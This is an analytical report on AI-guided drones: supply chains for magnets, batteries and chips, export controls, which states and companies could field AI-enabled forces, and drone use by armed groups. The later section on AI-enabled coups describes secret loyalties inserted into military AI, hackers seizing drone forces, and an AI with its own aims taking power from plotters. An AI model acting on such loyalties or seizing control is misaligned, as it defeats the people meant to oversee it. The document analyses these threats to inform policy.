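Because small vision models are so widespread, controls on AI-guided drones have to focus on hardware. Motors and batteries have to be manufactured and can't be copied like files, so governments can count and withhold them. But nearly all drone hardware is also used in ordinary products.

### The parts of a drone

For *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, Tollast (2025) interviewed 18 specialists about how hard it is to build small drones without Chinese parts. The table below draws mainly on that study and on CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Ground robots use larger versions of many of the same parts.

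| Part | Main suppliers | Civilian uses | How easily a maker can replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Carbon fibre mainly from Japan, the United States and China | Aircraft, cars, sports equipment | Easily for small drones, which can use cheaper materials; slowly for large ones |
| Motors and magnets | China, with about 90% of rare-earth magnets | Electric cars, wind turbines | Motors fairly easily; magnets with difficulty, at up to ten times the price |
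| Batteries | China, which refines most of the lithium and graphite | Electric cars, phones, power tools | Battery packs easily; the cells inside them with difficulty |
| Cameras | Sony and many others; China for most thermal lenses | Phones, security cameras | Ordinary cameras easily; thermal ones with difficulty in large numbers |
| Flight-control chips | Europe, China, Taiwan | Cars, appliances, factory machines | Fairly easily, at a higher price |
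| Processors for onboard AI | American companies lead | Robots, smart cameras, hobby computers | Partly, with weaker Chinese boards |
| Radios and optical fibre | Many countries for radios; China for much of the fibre | Phones, model aircraft, broadband | Radios easily; fibre less so |
| Explosives | Licensed makers in dozens of countries | Few for military types; mines and quarries use others | Easily for an army that has artillery ammunition |

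The supply chain for flight controllers, the circuit boards that turn a pilot's commands into motor speeds, links European and Chinese companies. STMicroelectronics, a European company, designs the most common family of chips used in these boards and recently expanded production in China to keep its costs competitive. ArteryTek, a Chinese company, sells a comparable chip. A government that wanted to ban chips made in China would first have to find them, and in a 2024 American survey of 200 companies, 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained any.

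Avoiding Chinese parts usually costs more. In Tollast's comparison, a Chinese flight controller and its motor electronics cost about $70 from a Ukrainian supplier, while an equivalent pair that met American rules cost about $180. According to DroneXL (2026), a Chinese motor costs around $70 and a Ukrainian one about $150.

### Ukrainian and Russian production

Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about three million in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. By early 2026 its factories could make more than eight million a year. The figure for 2025 is plausible, since Ukraine says it uses about 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, values all the aerial drones Ukraine made in 2025 at $6.3 billion, more than twice the 2024 value. Ground robots came to $252 million, six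 times as much as in 2024.

Russia's output is harder to establish. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, says only that Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them FPV drones. Russia launched more than 54,000 of the larger Shahed-type drones in 2025, or about 150 a day. Unless it was using up a large stock, it must have been making or importing them at close to that rate.

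Both countries depend on Chinese parts. How much Ukraine depends on them varies widely with what people count.

| What was counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Members of Ukraine's arms makers' association that use no Chinese parts | 5% |
| Ukrainian drone makers that depend on Chinese parts | almost 89% |
| Chinese share of the components in Ukrainian drones, 2025 | about 38% |
| Imported drone parts that came directly from China, early 2024 | nearly 90% |
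| Imported drone parts that came directly from China, January to August 2026 | 28% |

The first figure comes from The Kyiv Independent, the second from Just Security and the third from Defence24, a Polish defence website. The last two are Ukrainian customs data reported in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026). Together they suggest that nearly every maker still uses some Chinese parts, but far fewer of them than in 2022.

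The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Kullab reports that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, disputes the 38 percent figure, according to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026). Parts made in Ukraine may also contain imported components, since the motors need foreign magnets and the batteries need foreign cells.

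Some companies have replaced most of their Chinese parts. Vyriy, which bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago, now says that 70 to 80 percent are Ukrainian. Others make drones with no Chinese components. Doing this across the industry would be much harder. A TAF executive cited by Kullab says that using only Western parts could make drones up to 60 percent more expensive and reduce output by about as much. A 60 percent price rise alone would reduce what a fixed budget can buy by only 37.5 percent, so the estimate seems to allow for shortages too.

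The worst shortage may be in the sensors for thermal cameras, which let drones find targets at night. Europe makes about 600,000 a year, and Ukraine needs an estimated four million. In August 2026 Ukraine reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union rules so it could keep buying Chinese components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

American makers face even higher costs. Steckler quotes one who says that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", and explains that American rules limit Chinese parts in weapons. The figure looks exaggerated for a whole drone. The US Army's 2026 budget lists six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. That is 15 to 19 times the $300 to $400 that Ukraine pays for an FPV drone. Even so, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors,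 batteries or controllers.

### AI processors in Russian drones

The United States and its allies have the advantage in only one important part, the processor that runs vision software on board. Steckler says they dominate the market for chips such as Nvidia's Jetson. American rules have barred sales of these chips to Russia since 2022, but Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U, the Russian drone that selects its own targets, carried a Jetson on a Chinese-made board.

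If Russia was using the estimated 30 to 50 V2Us a day, it would need a regular supply of 11,000 to 18,000 such processors a year. Other types of Russian drone also contain foreign parts. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (September 2026) reported that Ukraine was recording the serial number of every part it recovered from jet-powered Shaheds. Serial numbers may help investigators find the sellers, but only after the parts have reached Russia.

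These processors are much harder to track than the servers in a data centre. Each is about the size of a bank card, and makers of robots and industrial cameras buy them in large numbers. Russia also has a substitute in the Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese hobby computer that some of its FPV drones carry to help them fly without a radio link. The export rules have probably made good processors more expensive for Russia, but they have not stopped it from using AI in its drones.

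### Whether magnets and batteries are a choke point

China has a stronger position in magnets. Small electric motors use magnets made from neodymium, a rare-earth metal, because these magnets are very powerful for their weight. CSIS estimates that each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams. A drone with four motors therefore needs 20 to 60 grams, and Ukraine's three million FPV drones needed 60 to 180 tonnes.

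Tollast and the drone specialist Michael Dewhirst estimate that the drone purchases Ukraine and NATO have announced could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. European factories were expected to make about 2,000 tonnes in 2025, so they could in principle supply the drones if they could get the neodymium and if governments put drones ahead of cars.

Magnets are very hard to police because each drone needs only a small quantity. A large wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms of them, and 300 kg would be enough for 5,000 to 15,000 drones. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 FPV drones and, by its own count, damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft. The motors of all 117 drones together would have contained between 2 and 7 kg of magnets.

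Batteries also depend on China, which processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of the graphite used in batteries. China exploited this position in 2024, when it suspended battery exports to the American drone maker Skydio because of the company's cooperation with Taiwan, forcing Skydio to ration its batteries, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis.

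| Test | Rare-earth magnets | Battery cells | Onboard AI processors | Military explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Yes for light electric drones, no for those with fuel engines | Yes for electric drones | Only for onboard AI | Yes for most armed drones |
| No substitute | Partly: weaker magnets add weight | Partly: several battery types work | Partly: weaker boards do simpler jobs | No: many explosives and old munitions work |
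| Few producers | Yes, for now | Partly: refining is concentrated in China | Partly: Chinese alternatives exist | No |
| Detection | No | No | No | Partly: licences and guarded depots |
| Distinguishability | No | No | No | Mostly |
| No free copying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By these tests, magnets and batteries are a choke point for mass production in countries that China chooses not to supply. Those countries can still build drones, but fewer of them and at a higher price, whereas a state that cannot get fissile material cannot build a bomb at all. A buyer who wants only a few hundred drones can get finished motors and batteries from hobby shops.

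Russia may be the customer most exposed to a Chinese cutoff. Experts told Kullab that it depends on China even more than Ukraine does, partly because sanctions close other markets to it. But China has little wish to cut Russia off. According to Stars and Stripes, a Reuters investigation found Chinese companies sending engines, control systems and navigation equipment directly to the maker of Russia's Garpiya drones. The nuclear suppliers often disagreed, but most of them wanted fewer nuclear states, whereas China has been choosing which side gets more drones.

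China also weakens its position each time it withholds supplies. Ukraine has begun making motors and flight controllers, an Australian company now supplies motors to an American one, and the US government guarantees high prices to a domestic magnet producer. Building refineries to replace China's will take years, so its control over materials is likely to outlast its control over finished parts.

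### What the export rules cover

Governments wrote the oldest rules on drone exports with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in mind. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement set up by the United States and six other countries in 1987, now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the strictest category covers complete drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to approve exports of these drones only on "rare occasions" and never to export the factories that make them. A more flexible category includes other drones with a range of at least 300 km, such as the Shahed, which carries about 50 kg. Ordinary FPV drones are too small for either category.

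The United States now interprets these rules more loosely. In 2020 it began treating some of the largest drones as if they belonged in the flexible category, as long as they flew no faster than 800 km/h. Since September 2025 it has reviewed drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that this could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. An American official said the aim was to become the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

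China is not in the regime, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and press and expert reports say it exports the largest drones. American restraint therefore seems to have affected who sold large drones more than whether buyers could get them. It may also have prevented some sales that nobody recorded. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues for going further. It argues that missiles and drones are already widely available and that spreading American ones to chosen buyers would improve security.

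The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. Besides drones designed for military use, its lists cover civilian drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some that can fly for half an hour in strong winds. A typical armed FPV drone flies for 15 minutes, well short of either limit, and most of its parts are too ordinary to appear on the lists. Members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any change.

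China's own rules matter more for small drones because they extend to parts. On 19 October 2026, China announced a revision that took effect on 18 November. Exporters now need a licence for autopilots and engines specially designed for drones, for some related technologies, and for drones above certain thresholds, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The thresholds include an endurance of three hours and high-capacity spraying equipment, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026). China also eased exports of some products now common in civilian life. A typical FPV drone would fall well below the endurance threshold, although its autopilot might need a licence.

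China says the revision serves national security and non-proliferation. It gave the same reasons on 5 August, when it imposed a strict case-by-case review on drone parts bound for the United States (Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026)). But an AFP report in Moldova Suverană's *China anunță reguli mai stricte privind exportul de drone cu dublă utilizare* describes the August measure as a response to American trade sanctions. The stated reasons therefore do not reliably predict who will get a licence.

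It is too early to judge the November rules, but China has been tightening its controls for several years, and the earlier rules had some effect. They left Ukrainian units short of the Mavic, a popular Chinese camera drone, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales*. Kullab found that they caused delays, raised costs and pushed Ukrainian companies towards middlemen, but did not stop the flow of parts. Ukrainian buyers of optical fibre have also reported that Russians outbid them after a Chinese seller had accepted their offer.

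CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* goes further and says the restrictions are weakening Ukraine's ability to make the drones it needs at the front. The restrictions may have limited production, but Ukraine's output of FPV drones still rose steeply through 2025.

Manufacturers can also build limits into a drone's software, the kind of measure Kreps preferred to a ban, but such limits have worked poorly in the war in Ukraine. DJI, the Chinese company that makes the Mavic, officially barred exports for use in the war and sold its drones with altitude limits. Both armies obtained the drones anyway and reprogrammed them. By one account, users modified DJI's software 40 times in two years. Software limits may still stop a careless owner or an attacker without technical help.

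### Explosives

Military explosives are easier to distinguish from civilian goods than the other parts of an armed drone, such as motors and cameras, because governments license the companies that make them and guard the places that store them. But any country with an army already has explosives. Ukrainian and Russian drones have carried grenades, mines and warheads taken from anti-tank missiles.

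The amount of explosive needed is also small by military standards. Three million FPV drones carrying a kilogram each would need 3,000 tonnes, about as much as 300,000 to 400,000 standard artillery shells contain, and Steckler says Ukraine fires millions of shells a year. Explosives could still limit how fast a country makes better warheads. CSIS warns that losing a single chemical ingredient could halt production of a whole class of drones. Controls on explosives are more of an obstacle to people who have no army to supply them, but even then the controls have gaps, because mines and quarries use large amounts of commercial explosive.

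### General-purpose robots

Farm drones have already shown how a civilian robot can become a weapon. Ukraine's heavy bomber drones are closely related to agricultural ones, and some use motors that a company in Shenzhen made for spraying crops in wet weather. There are too many farm drones for inspectors to treat them all as weapons. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its own were in use around the world.

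Ground robots are at an earlier stage than aerial drones. The KSE Institute says they developed more slowly partly because fewer ready-made components were available. In 2025, machines for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded accounted for 61 percent of the value of Ukraine's ground robots. Civilian delivery robots do similar work, so they could be useful to an army long before anyone trusted them with a weapon.

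Humanoid robots could make civilian and military machines even harder to tell apart. They are designed to work in human spaces and use human tools, which in principle include weapons. If one machine can learn many jobs from new software, a country with a million civilian humanoids would have done most of the manufacturing for a military force without breaking any rule. A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel is in a similar position, but it still needs an enrichment plant to turn that fuel into weapons material, whereas the country with robots would need only new software, which it could copy from one machine to all the others.

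That comparison assumes that the robots would work in a war. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes Ukraine's ground robots as experimental and reports that they struggle over the last stretch to the front, where the enemy can see them and communications fail. Waymo's driverless cars, which have far more sensors and power than a small robot, still need help from remote staff in difficult situations, as Steckler points out. A robot that works well in a warehouse may be of little use in mud or under fire. Better software could solve some of these problems, but it can't add armour or a larger battery.

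In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. DJI's experience suggests that such promises do little to restrain customers. A manufacturer that can update its robots remotely has more control, because it could disable any that are misused. But a government could also order it to use the same connection to convert a civilian fleet to military use.

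### Automated factories

Making a few drones is easy, but making millions of reliable ones takes industrial experience. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that many people could build a motor, but that the hard part was building 10,000 identical ones cheaply. Chinese companies have spent 30 years learning how. Wages matter too. One Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

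Automation could weaken both barriers. If robots did the work, high wages would be less of a disadvantage, and software could supply much of the skill that Chinese factories built up through practice. Automated factories might also make the robots for more factories, so that production kept doubling. A country with little industry today could then buy or copy a production system instead of spending decades developing one, and hardware would spread a little more like software.

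The main reply is that materials limit how many drones a factory can make. Suppose a country made three million drones a year and doubled its output annually. After three years it would be making 24 million a year and would need 480 to 1,440 tonnes of magnets, a large part of Europe's current output. It would also need more lithium, graphite and chips. CSIS says manufacturers cannot quickly increase the supply of carbon fibre, and companies trying to make magnets outside China face technical, regulatory and environmental obstacles that automating final drone assembly would not remove.

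Factories and refineries also need electricity, and AI has already increased competition for the equipment that generates it. Steckler reports that American builders of uncrewed ships have to compete for Caterpillar's engines with companies that want them for data-centre generators.

AI might help engineers refine metals more cheaply or design motors that need less neodymium, so these limits could loosen too. They would probably loosen more slowly than the limits on factory work, because people would still have to open mines and build refineries and power stations. Even if they never loosened, they would mainly restrict states that want millions of drones. A force of 10,000 small drones needs only 200 to 600 kg of magnets, about as much as one or two large wind turbines contain.

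## Which states and companies could field AI-enabled forces

A government that has the parts and the software still has to turn them into a force that can fight. If only a few governments can do this, organisation might limit the spread of AI-enabled weapons as fissile material limits the spread of nuclear ones.

### Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argued that adopting a new way of fighting requires both money for the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz applied this theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), using the aircraft carrier as one example. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used carrier planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese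 navies were less committed to battleships and realised that a carrier could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to build up a carrier force and failed.

Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it grew out of commercial products and ran on cheap hardware, and slowly if it needed expensive computing or purely military research. Small drones have spread quickly, while a few companies still control the largest AI models. He also expected armed forces to resist anything that threatened their most prestigious jobs. Replacing fighter jets with drone swarms would threaten the pilots who dominate the US Air Force, while software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten any prestigious jobs.

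The theory is hard to test because nobody can easily measure how adaptable an organisation is before it has adapted or failed to. When Horowitz studied which armed groups took up suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a sign of its flexibility. Critics on H-Diplo, an online forum on international history, thought size was a better measure.

### What the sceptics got right and wrong

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that building advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other industries, and that using them takes infrastructure and trained organisations. They looked at surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target and then crash into it. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled with these, so Gilli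 and Gilli concluded that fears that drones would spread rapidly were greatly exaggerated.

An article in The Diplomat pointed out that France had given up after almost 15 years of failed drone programmes and decided to buy American Reapers. Iraq's first drone strike had killed Iraqi soldiers by mistake. Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the Predator, an American drone that was already 20 years old, and Iran had a long history of showing off fake weapons.

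Turkey and Iran have both developed military drones that other countries use or copy. Turkish TB2 drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020. Iran's Shahed-136 costs $20,000 to $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 km (Horowitz and Kahn 2026, *First Ukraine, Now Iran*). Russia builds its own version and aims to make up to 1,000 a day. The United States reverse-engineered the Shahed to produce a drone called LUCAS, which it first used in combat in 2026, against Iran.

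A cheap drone can fail most of the time and still be worth launching, and civilian industry could supply most of what it needed. Gilli and Gilli had assumed that a drone had to be reliable and perform well to matter.

Gilli and Gilli's point about organisation has held up better. Steckler reports that Ukraine has more than 30 drone training centres and trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025. Soldiers told him that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. But Ukraine built this system within a few years while fighting off an invasion, so the organisational barrier was lower than Gilli and Gilli thought, at least for a country that has good engineers and is forced to adapt.

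*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection, based on air defence. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which aircraft try to evade enemy sensors and defenders try to detect them without revealing their own radars. Drones are as vulnerable in this contest as other aircraft, so they need support from jammers, decoys, artillery and skilled crews.

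Calcara and colleagues studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones alone would not let a weak state overcome a stronger one. Azerbaijan, often cited as a country that won with drones, outspent Armenia on defence by $2.2 billion to $638 million in 2020, the year they fought over Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey also supplied troops to operate the equipment, and some sources say Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. In the most important battle, for the city of Shusha, fog kept Azerbaijan's drones from attacking armoured vehicles, and its special forces had to fight in the streets.

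Earlier research looked at large drones such as the TB2. The cheap drones that came into mass use afterwards have changed the cost of air defence. Horowitz and Kahn report that defenders can often shoot down up to 80 percent of a wave of Shaheds, but a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed. By 2 March 2026, three days into the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 Iranian drones launched at it. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

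Defenders are adapting in turn. Just Security puts the price of Ukraine's Sting, a drone that hunts other drones, at about $2,500, while a Shahed costs $35,000. The contest between hiding and finding has therefore continued, but both sides are using much cheaper weapons than Calcara and colleagues expected.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, partly because cheap precision weapons have made it so hard for armies to manoeuvre. Much of this is compatible with Calcara and colleagues' view that drones don't win wars by themselves. Ukraine also has artillery, Western air defences and foreign money, and after almost five years it has held off a stronger invader without defeating it.

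### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, asks why even the world's richest military adopts AI slowly. He studies autonomous drones because they are among the hardest kinds of military AI to adopt, and sorts the obstacles into eight groups.

| Barrier | American example | What a total war would change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems could remain |
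| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025 | Old habits give way, though probably after early losses |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Most of the delay disappears |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Most opposition disappears, probably first |
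| Industrial challenges | Makers depend on Chinese parts and pay about ten times Ukrainian wages | Output rises, but missing parts and high costs remain |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter flew a year after the contract but needed six more years of tests and development | Tests get shorter, but troops still need equipment that works |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat | Units learn faster, but the work stays complex |
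| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals speed up, but commanders keep the final say |

A total war would therefore remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers, and the cultural one after a delay. It would lower the other five without removing them. Steckler mainly worries that a war might end before the United States had adapted. In the Second World War, the United States had two years to prepare before it joined the fighting.

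The Army's pairing of helicopters with Shadow drones shows how an organisation can reward the wrong thing. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed because they had better drones in the field. The Army still named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

Simple weapons can get through the same system much faster. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and the drone was used in combat less than a year later.

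Software has also spread faster than hardware. An official told Steckler's sources that image recognition raised the number of targets the Maven targeting system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, finding targets probably no longer limited the bombing. Steckler adds that the strikes did not bring strategic success.

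These barriers are typical of a large, long-established military whose country faces no immediate threat to its survival. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but can now do it in as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it."

### Ranking the states

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that four things will decide military power in this field: drone factories, AI and the computing behind it, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them. The article is an opinion piece by a technology investor, but its list is a reasonable basis for comparing states. The table is ordered roughly from most to least capable, and its judgements are approximate.

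| States | What they could plausibly field | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| China | Very large forces of drones and robots, with strong AI of its own | An organisation that has not fought a war since 1979 |
| United States | The most advanced AI and autonomous aircraft, but fewer cheap drones | Mass production at low cost |
| Ukraine and Russia | Millions of small drones a year, with growing autonomy | Imported parts |
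| Israel and Turkey | Advanced drones for themselves and for export | Size of their industry and armed forces |
| Industrial middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, France and Australia | Substantial forces after some years of investment | Willingness to reorganise and to buy in large numbers |
| Iran | Tens of thousands of one-way attack drones | Enemies that can bomb its factories and launch sites |
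| Poor or small states | Hundreds or a few thousand drones, bought or donated | Trained crews and the supplier's consent |

The United States clearly has the money to field more cheap precision weapons. Horowitz and Kahn say it spends less than 0.5 percent of its defence budget on fielding them. The budget is about $1 trillion, so that is under $5 billion, less than the value of the aerial drones Ukraine made in 2025 ($6.3 billion). The Pentagon plans to buy 300,000 drones by 2027, whereas Ukraine can make more than eight million a year.

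Chinese companies hold over 80 percent of the world's commercial drone market, but China has little combat data of its own. Ferguson thinks any combat data it gets from Russia and Iran is much worse than Ukraine's. A shortage of advanced chips also limits how much AI China can run.

The middle powers have a strong motive to catch up because, as Horowitz pointed out in 2018, rich countries with few recruits gain the most from replacing soldiers with machines. France's failure with large surveillance drones is a poor guide to whether it could build small ones, which are much simpler. It is less clear whether its armed forces would give up expensive aircraft to pay for them.

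Poor states can get much of the organisation they lack from foreign suppliers. Azerbaijan bought TB2 drones from Turkey, which also provided expertise, and about 240 loitering munitions from Israel. Several governments openly sell armed drones, whereas no state is known to have sold another a finished nuclear weapon. However, a buyer that depends on foreign crews and spare parts may lose its force if the supplier stops providing them.

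Ferguson expects AI to strongly favour the major powers, since coordinating enormous drone forces will take enormous data centres. He also expects many second-tier powers to acquire significant AI-enabled drone forces. Both can happen, because the number of states with a useful force can grow while the leaders pull further ahead. The premise that no other barrier exists is therefore roughly right for a modest force, but wrong for one that could match a great power's.

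### Could such a force replace a nuclear deterrent?

Iran is the closest thing to a test of whether drones and missiles can deter an attack. It had a large stock of Shahed drones and missiles in February 2026, but the United States and Israel attacked anyway. Iran then fired thousands of drones at Israel, American bases and other countries in the region. One drone attack killed six American service members, and Iranian strikes destroyed some American radars. Ferguson calls the outcome an American defeat. Others would dispute that, but the drones did make the war more expensive.

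The test has limits. Shaheds mostly fly to fixed coordinates, so a force that could hunt moving targets might deter an attacker more. Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack either. Iran struck Israel and American forces, and Ukraine regularly bombs oil facilities deep inside Russia, although Israel, the United States and Russia all have them.

Drones can slow an invasion and increase the invader's losses, which may be enough for a country that expects its allies to help. They are also easier to hide and disperse than a handful of nuclear bombs. But the evidence from Iran suggests that a government that feared being overthrown by a superpower would have little reason to accept drones as a replacement for nuclear weapons.

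### Companies

Some companies have capabilities that many governments lack, though none has a complete armed force.

| Type of company | What it has | What it lacks | The state's hold over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | The strongest models and the computing to run them | Weapons, explosives and troops | Laws, contracts and control of the territory where the data centres stand |
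| Drone and robot makers, such as SkyFall and Anduril | Designs, factories and engineers | Explosives in quantity, intelligence on targets, income without military orders | Licences and purchasing |
| Software contractors, such as Palantir | Systems that link military data to targeting | Weapons and the authority to use them | Contracts and access to secret data |

Small companies can be very good at one part of building an AI-enabled force. The Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100 in the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, more than ten points ahead of the next entrant. Foundation, which makes humanoid robot soldiers, has already tested them in Ukraine and plans front-line tests with the American military within months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*. SkyFall and Foundation both still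 need a government as a customer.

An AI developer's main power over military use of its models is to refuse to supply them, but refusal has limited effect while rivals offer similar models. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, and each faced criticism and resignations.

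That could change if one company moved far ahead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments may come to rely on very advanced AI for critical operations, giving political power to the companies that control it even if nobody planned this. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a scenario in which officials still sign the orders, but machine-run infrastructure determines which options they have.

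A government can always send police or soldiers to take over a company's data centre. This is a strong check on the company as long as the police and soldiers are people, but it would be much weaker if they were machines that ran on the company's software.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Every ruler has so far needed many people to carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that this restrains governments because police and soldiers come from the population, and may revolt against a government that harms it too badly or refuse to defend that government. An army of machines would remove much of that risk. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a dictator could design such an army to be totally loyal and use it to put down uprisings.

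AI could greatly reduce the number of people needed for a large drone attack, making a conspiracy to launch one far easier to organise. CSIS counts three to six people per drone strike, so 10,000 simultaneous strikes would take 30,000 to 60,000 people. If one person could supervise 100 drones, the same attack would take 100 supervisors, plus the people who prepare and maintain the machines.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this into a theory of AI-enabled coups, which Davidson discussed in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). The summary of another interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), describes three routes: plotters could subvert an existing military, a private group could build its own robotic force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

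Building a private force looks the hardest. The group would need factories, explosives and time, and the state would probably notice. Subverting an existing force avoids most of these problems, because the state has already paid for the weapons and overcome the barriers Steckler describes. An insider might give the software a secret loyalty during development, or a hacker might take it over later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a cyberattack on such an army would be unusually attractive to a foreign enemy, who could take control of the weapons rather than only disable them.

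Steckler expects autonomy to increase the demand for engineers, mechanics and mission planners, and these people could refuse to work. But their refusal would take effect more slowly than a soldier's refusal to fire. A strike by mechanics might take days or weeks to ground a drone force, and a coup could be over by then.

Governments can also divide control of their forces, as many already do to prevent coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing digital control works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Separate commanders for the army and the police would offer little protection if both forces ran on the same company's model.

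Someone who seized power this way would also have to trust the AI. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take power instead, because few people would be left to control it. This risk might deter only careful plotters.

Leaders already in office may deserve more attention than coups. Research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* finds that such leaders erode democracies today more often than classic coups do. A leader in office could introduce the machines gradually, for ordinary military reasons, and would command them without having to capture them. Horowitz noted in 2018 that autocracies have a particular incentive to rely less on human soldiers because they distrust their own people.

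No state could do this with its current forces, because nearly all drones still need human pilots. Soldiers are also an imperfect safeguard, since they have carried out many coups and massacres. Machines could in principle be a better one if their designers made them refuse unlawful orders, but anyone able to change the software could remove that restriction.

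## What armed groups, criminals and individuals could acquire

Armed groups have less money than most states, no defence industry and few safe places to train, so the barriers that slow governments down ought to hold them back even more. Whether they do depends on what a group is trying to achieve. Four levels of capability need separating:

1. A single guided drone: one armed drone reaches a target that its user has chosen.
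2. Repeated attacks: a group carries out dozens or hundreds of drone attacks over months or years.
3. A sustained force: a group can replace the drones and pilots it loses, and uses drones as a regular part of a war.
4. Nuclear-scale destruction: a group kills tens of thousands of people in one attack.

The first three levels don't require AI. Almost all the drones that armed groups have used so far were piloted by people or flew to fixed coordinates.

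### The record of drone attacks

A study that Kreps cites found 440 armed drone attacks by non-state groups up to March 2020. Nearly all took place after July 2016, and 433 were in the Middle East and North Africa. Armed groups elsewhere have since started using drones.

The table draws mainly on *The ungoverned sky* by Paterson and Khalil (2026) and on a Reuters investigation, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026). The levels are rough judgements.

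| Group | Record | Source of drones or skills | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah, Lebanon | Surveillance flights over Israel by 2004, explosive drones later | Iran | Sustained force |
| Houthis, Yemen | Long-range attacks on Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel | Iranian technical and logistical support | Sustained force |
| Hamas, Gaza | More than 100 drones in the attack of 7 October 2023 | Iranian support, modified commercial drones | Repeated attacks |
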